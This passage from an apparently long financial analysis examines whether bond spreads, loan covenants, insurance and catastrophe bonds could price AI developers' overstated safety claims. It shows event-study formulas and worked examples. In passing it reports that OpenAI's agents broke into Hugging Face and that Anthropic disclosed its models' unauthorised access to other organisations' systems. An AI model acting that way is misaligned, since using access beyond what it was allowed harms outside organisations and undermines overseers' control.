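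The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds backed by their senior loans, perhaps as early as the first quarter of 2027. The sale would give outsiders a regular market price for debt that finances Anthropic's chips. But Broadcom supports the underlying loans, so that price would depend heavily on Broadcom's credit. The junior debt, whose price would respond more to news about Anthropic, will probably remain with private funds that publish few prices.

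### Oracle as a bet on OpenAI

According to 鲍, Standard & Poor's estimates that about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue comes from OpenAI. If OpenAI cannot pay, Oracle will still owe money on the data centres it has built and leased to serve OpenAI. Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in the main Bloomberg index of US investment-grade corporate debt, more than any other non-financial company. Investors therefore watch its bonds and credit default swaps for signs of trouble in AI.

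The price of Oracle's debt is still a weak measure of doubts about OpenAI's safety. Suppose a scandal raises the yearly chance that OpenAI fails by 1 percentage point, and that Oracle would default in one in five such failures. Oracle's yearly chance of default then rises by 0.2 percentage points. If lenders lose 60% in a default, the scandal justifies an extra 60 basis points of yearly interest on OpenAI's debt but only 12 on Oracle's.

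The cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years almost doubled, from a record close of 198 basis points on 17 July (赵, *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*) to 385 on 4 December (BriefTea, *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*). At that point, Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, almost the same as the junior notes in Anthropic's June deal, although Standard & Poor's still rated Oracle investment grade.

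On 4 December alone, the swap rate rose by 21 basis points after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. This supports the idea that Oracle's lenders watch OpenAI closely. But they were reacting to its revenue, which affects its ability to pay Oracle much more directly than a broken safety promise does.

### SpaceX and the large technology companies

SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, shortly after its public offering. Investors had placed orders for nearly $90 billion, but within 48 hours the spread on the ten-year bond had widened to more than 160 basis points. The spread on the longest bonds reached 201 basis points, well above the average of 167 for BB-rated bonds, although SpaceX had an investment-grade rating. Traders told reporters that many buyers had only wanted a quick profit and all tried to sell at once.

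Bondholders in the sale worried about SpaceX's 2025 loss of $4.9 billion, on revenue of $18.7 billion, and expected the company to borrow much more. The Business Times' *‘A lot of leeway’* (2026) similarly points to heavy spending, cash burn and dependence on future growth. The rating agency Fitch also worried about the company's reliance on Elon Musk. Of these concerns, Fitch's comes closest to a judgement about management, but it is about what would happen without Musk, not whether the company's statements about AI safety are true.

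In October, *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) linked the rising cost of a new private loan to fears about AI. The most expensive part of the loan would cost up to 8.75%, compared with 6.65% for the most expensive of the June bonds (Hoffman, 2026, *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*). Investors can sell a public bond more easily than a private loan, so fear may account for only part of the 210-basis-point difference. The fears in credit markets that month were mostly doubts about whether AI investments would pay off, judging by KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*.

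Default insurance on Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia also reached record prices in mid-October, but remained much cheaper than insurance on Oracle. Heavy borrowing does not affect every company equally. Nvidia sold $25 billion of debt, the same amount as SpaceX, but spreads on its long bonds had widened by only 11 to 12 basis points afterward. Spreads on Alphabet's long bonds had narrowed after a recent sale. Both companies earn large profits. Alphabet also owns about 14% of Anthropic, but its advertising income is so large that only an extreme safety failure at Anthropic would threaten Alphabet's bondholders.

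### The reasons analysts gave

| Date in 2026 | Debt | Change | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | SpaceX bonds | Long bonds traded at wider spreads than average BB debt within 48 hours | New supply, losses, short-term sellers, reliance on Musk |
| 17 July | Oracle default swaps | Up about 10 basis points to 198 | Rating cut, negative cash flow, release of the competing AI model Kimi K3 |
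| 14 October | Oracle default swaps | Up 26 basis points to 288 | Doubts about returns on AI spending, interest costs |
| Late October | Anthropic chip loans | Higher rates and stronger guarantee before signing | Rising interest rates, AI market risk, unsold debt |
| 4 December | Oracle default swaps | Up 21 basis points to 385 | AI spending, OpenAI's missed revenue goal |

Supply appears so often partly because AI companies borrowed so much so quickly. By late June they had issued $236 billion of debt that year, 357% more than in the same period of 2025, according to Morgan Stanley figures that 鲍 cites. A fund that already holds as much AI debt as its rules allow cannot buy more, even if it trusts every borrower. Spreads can therefore widen without any new doubt about a company's honesty.

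Reporters usually get these explanations by asking a few traders why a price moved, not by measuring the causes, and traders may mention the most obvious news of the day. Any of these prices could include a small charge for distrust that nobody named. The Kimi K3 case suggests that lenders respond to news about AI models when it threatens a borrower's revenue. They might respond to safety news the same way if they expected customers or regulators to react.

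### Prices around safety events

Oracle's record of 17 July came in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The timing is little evidence of a link, because Standard & Poor's had lowered Oracle's rating the previous week and technology investors were worried about Kimi K3 that day.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, between two of the price dates in the table. Oracle's swap rate rose by 97 basis points from 14 October to 4 December, including 21 on the last day. The other 76 accumulated over seven weeks that included the suit, Anthropic's $63 billion deal and continuing worries about AI spending. Only daily prices from around the filing could show whether lenders reacted to the suit.

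Anthropic's prospectus is even harder to interpret. On 26 October investors could read for the first time about its models' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The same document disclosed large losses, and the company announced its chip financing that day. KSL carried a report that both the losses and the security concerns might weaken demand for Anthropic's shares, but lenders had already agreed the terms of the new debt.

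Changes to safety frameworks have less obvious dates. A developer can replace a framework on its website, and investors may learn of the change weeks later from a journalist. A lender might not consider the change bad news, since a developer that drops a promise to pause could earn more in the short term.

xAI offers a possible earlier test, because it had raised about $5 billion of debt shortly before its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025. The failure was sudden and public, so dealers' quotes from before and after it could reveal whether lenders cared. But a fall in price would show that they disliked the failure or its commercial effects. It would be evidence of a penalty for overstatement only if xAI had made a specific claim that the episode disproved.

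### An event study

An event study measures how much a price moves around a piece of news, after subtracting the movement that would probably have happened anyway. A researcher should choose the events and record the exact time of each before looking at any prices. Otherwise it is tempting to keep the events that seem to have worked. For each developer and day, the calculation is:

**abnormal change = change in the developer's spread − β × change in spreads of comparable companies**

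β measures how strongly the developer's spread usually moves with the others, and the researcher estimates it from ordinary days before the event. Suppose SpaceX's spread widens by 18 basis points over three days while spreads of comparable technology companies widen by 6. If β is 1.5, the market accounts for 9 of the 18, and the abnormal change is 9.

Subtracting market movements matters a great deal in a year like 2026. Between 17 July and 4 December, Oracle's swap rate rose by an average of almost 2 basis points per trading day. A study that ignored this trend would find that spreads widened by nearly 6 basis points, on average, over the three days around a randomly chosen event.

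The number of events needed depends on the size of the effect, δ, and on the standard deviation of the abnormal daily changes, σ. For a three-day window, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it is roughly:

**events needed = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √3 / δ]²**

The table applies this to two effects from the earlier evidence: 12.5 basis points for AI washing in China and 6 basis points for environmental overclaiming in the United States. Both come from long-run borrowing costs, so they are only a guide to how a sudden disclosure might affect prices.

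| Standard deviation of daily changes, basis points | Events to detect 12.5 basis points | Events to detect 6 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 4 | about 16 |
| 10 | about 15 | about 65 |
| 20 | about 60 | about 260 |

A study of a single event, such as California's suit, could detect only a very large reaction. The event would have to move spreads by about 24 basis points if the standard deviation is 5 basis points, and by about 97 if it is 20. Four events might be enough for a large company whose spreads vary little, but a study of a highly indebted AI company could well need dozens.

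The events also have to be independent. If one incident affects six developers and their abnormal changes have a correlation of 0.5, the six changes provide about as much information as 1.7 independent observations. The recorded price of debt that seldom trades may also be several days old. Extending the window from three days to ten gives the price time to adjust, but more than triples the numbers in the table.

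Even if spreads clearly widen after safety incidents, lenders may be charging for danger rather than for overstatement. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare incidents that contradicted a developer's specific claim with equally harmful incidents at developers that had warned of them. If spreads widen by 20 basis points after the contradicted claims and by 8 after the others, the difference of 12 is the better estimate of the price of overstatement. Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring the reaction in one. To detect a difference of 12.5 basis points, each group needs about 8 events if the standard deviation is 5 basis points and about 120 if it is 20.

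The layers of the chip financings could help separate the effects of news about Anthropic from those of news about Broadcom. A safety scandal that affects only Anthropic should widen the junior spread and leave the senior spread almost unchanged, while news about Broadcom should affect both. This test would require the private funds that hold the junior debt to share valuations based on market quotes rather than a manager's own model.

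A researcher would also have to account for other news and events that could move the price at the same time:

- A developer may announce new borrowing, as Anthropic did on the day it published its prospectus.
- Revenue figures, rating changes or a competitor's new model may appear in the same few days.
- Changes in interest rates or in demand for AI debt may affect risky borrowers more than their usual β predicts.
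- Investors may hear about an incident or a lawsuit before it becomes public, so part of the reaction comes before the window opens.
- A guarantor's finances may change, or the guarantor may offer lenders better protection.
- A government may punish a developer for keeping a safety promise, which also widens its spread.
- A scandal at one developer may send customers to its rivals, so the rivals make a poor comparison group.

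If the study found no reaction, lenders might still distrust safety claims. They may already assume that every developer exaggerates, and so would learn little from proof that one did. They may also protect themselves in ways that spreads do not show, as the banks in Anthropic's October deal did when they obtained a stronger guarantee as well as more interest.

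## What lenders, insurers and shareholders could demand

Even if lenders charge developers for overstating their safety work, the charge may be too small to change anyone's behaviour. Chinese companies that exaggerated their AI paid 12.5 basis points more. On the $18 billion of junior debt that banks were preparing for Anthropic's chips in the autumn of 2026, the same penalty would be

**$18 billion × 0.125% = $22.5 million a year**

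许 reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour. The penalty would cost the company about three hours of revenue a year. Interest still matters to Anthropic, because *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it made an operating loss that quarter. But even if it borrowed the entire sum it has committed to spend, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) puts at nearly $900 billion, the penalty would be about $1.1 billion a year, less than 2% of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

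### When lenders stay away

Lenders can do more damage by refusing to lend. In 2026 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, tried to borrow $10 billion against its shares in OpenAI. Some lenders balked because they could not reliably value a private company, and SoftBank cut the request to as little as $6 billion, according to The Decoder's *SoftBank reportedly slashes OpenAI-backed loan from $10 billion to $6 billion*. It later asked for $10 billion again and offered to guarantee the debt itself, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (2026). The lenders were worried about the value of the shares, not about safety, but their reluctance led SoftBank to offer them a claim on its other assets.

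A safety scandal could have a similar effect. Suppose it drives away half the buyers of the $18 billion of junior debt, and the remaining buyers demand an extra 150 basis points to buy all of it. The developer would pay an extra $270 million a year, twelve times the penalty above. A junk rating can also prevent many insurers and pension funds from buying the debt.

A developer can raise money from shareholders if lenders refuse. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If doubts about its safety claims had cut the price of those shares by 1%, the sale would have raised about $813 million less, which is as much as the 12.5-basis-point penalty would cost in 36 years.

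### Promises in a loan contract

Lenders can also add safety terms to the loan contract. The simplest is a *warranty* that the developer's public statements about safety are true. The developer should have to repeat it each time it draws money, because a company that arranged outside tests in January may have dropped them by June. Its lawyers will probably try to limit the warranty to what its managers know, which would give managers a reason not to check whether the statements are true.

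A *duty to report incidents* would require the borrower to tell lenders about failures that never become public. A lender with this term could have demanded reports of the incidents that California says OpenAI did not disclose. The contract would have to define an incident broadly enough to include near misses that caused no damage, but not so broadly that the lender receives too many reports because every blocked attempt counts.

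*Audit rights* would let lenders send an expert to inspect the developer's records. Few banks employ anyone who can judge whether a model is safe, but an expert could at least check whether the records match the developer's public claims. The developer will resist showing anything a competitor could use.

The harshest term would put the developer in default if it breaks its own safety framework. Lenders could then demand all their money back, but a developer that could not pay might fail and the lenders would share the loss, so they would probably waive the breach for a fee. The contract would have to specify the version of the framework in force at signing, since developers can rewrite these documents. A developer that expected this term might publish a weaker framework before borrowing.

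Some lawyers already recommend milder versions. Goulston & Storrs' *Lenders Beware* suggests that borrowers who depend on AI could state that they know of no misuse of their models, and promise to report serious model failures and maintain reasonable controls. The law firm does not expect such wording to become standard soon. Credit agreements had begun to include terms about AI by February 2025, according to LexisNexis' *New AI Provisions in Credit Agreements Tracker!* (2025), but lenders also face other AI risks. Bloomberg Law's *How AI Training Data Disputes May Shape Lending Risks* (2025) recommends covenants on borrowers' intellectual property rights, because lawsuits over training data could reduce a developer's ability to repay.

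Lenders would have to win these terms in a market that favours borrowers. LSTA's *Loan Market Covenant Trends* (2026) describes a long decline in covenant protection for lenders, with a slight improvement in the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that more lenders are signing agreements to negotiate together. This could help them secure safety terms, because a developer can ignore one bank's demands if another bank will lend without those terms.

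### An interest rate tied to safety

A contract could also raise the interest rate when a developer misses a safety target. A hypothetical version for a large developer might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Loan | $10 billion, fully drawn, at a spread of 200 basis points |
| Target | Outsiders test at least 90% of the year's new models for four weeks before release |
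| Verifier | An auditor whom the lenders choose and the developer pays through a separate fund |
| Step-up | 25 basis points for every 10 percentage points, or part of 10, below the target, up to 100 |
| False figures | The full 100 basis points for the whole year |

Suppose the developer releases 12 models and lets outsiders test eight of them. That is 67%, or 23 points below the target, so the developer pays a three-step penalty of 75 basis points, which comes to $75 million for the year.

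The developer could reduce this bill without making anything safer. If it described three of the four untested models as updates to older ones, it would have tested eight of nine models, or 89%, and would pay only $25 million. It could also release 28 small, harmless models and have outsiders test them all. It would then have tested 36 of 40, exactly 90%, and would pay nothing extra. At $1 million a test, this would cost $28 million and save $75 million.

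The developer might also decide that missing the target is cheaper. Anthropic earned about $183 million a day in the third quarter. If a four-week wait for a test cost a developer of that size 2% of its sales over that time, it would lose about $102 million. Testing one more of the 12 models would raise its score to 75% and save only $25 million in interest. The step-up would have to be about four times as large to make that test worthwhile.

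Lenders could prevent some of this by measuring the share of customers' use that goes to tested models, so that widely used updates count for more than small models nobody uses. They would still have to ensure that the developer gives testers enough access to find problems. Lenders who keep the extra interest profit when the developer misses its target, as Enel's bondholders did. If the interest went to safety research instead, lenders would have less reason to check the figures.

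There seems to be no public example of an AI developer borrowing at a rate tied to safety. But one of Anthropic's contracts contains a much larger step-up than the draft above. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but any issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Interest is added to the debt every quarter, so over five years $1 billion would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

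A supplier can therefore obtain a penalty of 400 basis points when it cares enough about a promise. According to Rijo, the suppliers' terms depend on how many chips arrive and how much revenue Anthropic earns. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts, and those parts could contain a safety condition, but the rules allow a company to omit only details it considers immaterial.

### Insurers

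An insurer has a more direct interest in safety than a lender, because it may have to pay for harm even if the developer stays solvent. It can question the developer before selling a policy, and in many places it can refuse to pay if the developer lied about something important. A developer that exaggerated its testing to get $500 million of cover could lose all of it when it makes a claim.

Insurers have little experience to help them price AI risk. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls this the core challenge of insuring AI. A car insurer can learn from millions of accidents even if some drivers lie about their habits. An insurer of advanced AI has to rely much more on the developer's account of its own precautions, so a false account can do more damage.

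Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover AI. State of AI's *AI in Client-Facing Contracts*, which draws on law firms' guidance, reports that W.R. Berkley has an exclusion for AI-related claims in several kinds of policy, including directors' liability insurance. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to check a company's safety claims, but the exclusion can make false safety claims more expensive for the company or its directors, who must pay if shareholders sue.

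Other policies may already cover AI without mentioning it. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). An insurer that has not asked about AI can hardly reward careful developers with lower premiums.

Insurers that cover company takeovers probably come closest to pricing the truth of AI claims. They pay the buyer if the seller's statements in the sale contract turn out to be false. According to JD Supra's *M&AI*, these insurers have begun to investigate target companies' AI themselves and to exclude some AI risks. They investigate only when someone buys a company, so they would not catch a developer that borrows without being sold.

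*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could manage, with some strain, a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but that larger ones are all but uninsurable. One of its proposals is a mutual, through which developers would insure one another. Members would have the expertise to question each other's safety claims and would lose money if they accepted false ones. But they would also be competitors, and might not want to show each other their test results.

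A government could insure the largest disasters instead. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay compulsory fees that rise with their risk, in exchange for government cover. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. To discourage lying, it would reward an answer when more respondents gave it than the respondents had predicted. No such programme exists, but if one did, a developer's public claims would matter less than what its rivals and other experts privately believe.

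### Catastrophe bonds

Investors already take on some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. They put money into a special-purpose vehicle and receive high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI, with developers paying the interest. A developer with a poor score on an independent safety index would pay more.

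Investors in an AI developer's catastrophe bonds would have a reason to care about harm that ordinary bondholders can ignore. If one of Alphabet's models caused $300 million of damage to a power grid, the company could still repay its ordinary bonds in full, but holders of its catastrophe bonds might lose their money.

The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Because the risk is new and hard to estimate, investors would want another four to six times that amount:

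**yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money invested**

If five developers paid $10 million each, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The higher figure is half the $1 billion in property damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's law. The incentive would also be small at first. A developer with $100 million of cover that moved from the top of the price range to the bottom would save $4 million a year, or about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue. AI Frontiers says the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made cover compulsory.

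According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), nobody has sold such a bond because investors and developers have no accepted way to decide when it should pay out. A court judgment would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system accessing computers without permission, would be quicker to confirm but might have little connection to the damage. A bond tied to unauthorized access might have paid out after the break-in at Hugging Face even if the break-in had cost almost nothing, but it would not pay out if a model gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice.

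Related markets are small too. The first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States was issued in 2026 and provided $67.5 million of protection (Evans, 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*). By early September, investors had bought no new catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks in the main private market that year (Evans, 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*). An AI disaster would probably also cause technology shares to fall, so investors in an AI catastrophe bond could lose money on the bond and their shares at the same time. A hurricane is much less likely to cause both losses, which is one reason investors like hurricane bonds.

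### Suppliers who also lend

Broadcom, Google and Amazon have more influence over Anthropic than most lenders do because they supply the computing power it needs. They know how much it uses and whether it pays. They could also lose a lot if it failed, because Broadcom guarantees much of Anthropic's chip debt, and Google and Amazon own shares in the company.

So far they have used this influence mainly to protect their business. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports. An Amazon credit facility becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. More revenue and more chips make repayment more likely, but they could also lead a developer to release models sooner.

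A supplier's profit from a sale can outweigh its expected loss from guaranteeing the buyer's debt. Suppose a supplier earns $6 billion on chips that it can sell only by providing such a guarantee, and would have to pay $15 billion if the buyer failed. The sale is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of failure is below 40%. If the supplier discovers that a false safety claim has hidden an increase in that chance from 10% to 14%, its expected profit falls from $4.5 billion to $3.9 billion. It could afford a thorough investigation and might then ask for a higher price, but it would still want to sell.

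### Shareholders with few votes

Anthropic's new shareholders can read its prospectus and sue if it is false, but they cannot outvote the founders. Public shareholders together have at most 49.9% of the vote, and Anthropic told them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven founders control the other 50.1% through a single share. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so public shareholders could then affect the outcome. Amazon and Google hold shares that generally carry no votes.

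At Anthropic, the shareholder with the most say over safety is the trust that elects a majority of the directors. A director can ask for internal test results that a bondholder would never see. The trustees have no money at stake, so they have less reason to hide a failure that would hurt the share price, but they also lose no money if they miss one.

Other shareholders can sell or refuse to buy. In November they did neither on a scale that hurt the company. They bought a record amount of stock even though the prospectus warned of catastrophe and described four models' unauthorised access. They may have considered safety and thought the price accounted for the risk, or they may have admired the company's candour.

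### Whether pressure teaches developers to keep quiet

All of these demands could backfire, because a developer can also narrow its claim-work gap by promising less. Alder, the hypothetical developer with the wider combined gap in the earlier example, could close that gap without testing another model by cutting its claims from 1.5 standard deviations above average to 0.25.

Some American companies said less about the environment in 2025. According to *From greenwashing to greenhushing* (Liberatore, 2025), utilities that had previously sold green bonds switched to ordinary ones, although their plans to use more renewable energy had not changed. Some companies also became vague about what they intended to build. Worldwide sales of labelled green bonds were about 10% lower in the first nine months of 2025 than a year earlier, mainly because of US companies. The article is a commentary rather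 than a study, and Liberatore manages bond funds for Nuveen, an investment firm that sells this kind of investment.

The episode shows that companies can change what they say without changing what they do. It is weaker evidence that punishing false claims leads companies to stay silent, because these companies mainly wanted to avoid attention from the new Trump administration. Companies elsewhere carried on much as before, and US sales of green bonds slowly restarted later in the year.

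In theory, lenders could encourage disclosure by assuming the worst about developers that stay silent. Suppose three developers let outsiders test 90%, 60% and 30% of their models, and lenders assume that any developer that doesn't publish its figure is at the average for the silent ones. The first developer gains by publishing its 90%. The other two now average 45%, so the second gains by publishing its 60%, and lenders can infer that the third has the lowest figure. This works only if lenders can check the figures and good developers have no other reason to stay silent. The utilities had such a reason in 2025. AI developers may have one too, since Anthropic expects its views on safety to bring political retaliation.

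Required disclosure is a better answer because it removes the option of saying nothing. Anthropic had a legal reason to tell investors about its models' unauthorised access, even if it might have preferred silence. But the rule has to require specific facts, since a developer can comply with California's law with a framework that promises very little. A duty to publish the share of models that outsiders tested, or the number of times the company lost control of one, would be harder to satisfy with vague language. Lenders can impose such a duty without legislation, for example by requiring a list of incidents every quarter, even from a developer that has stopped talking about safety in public.
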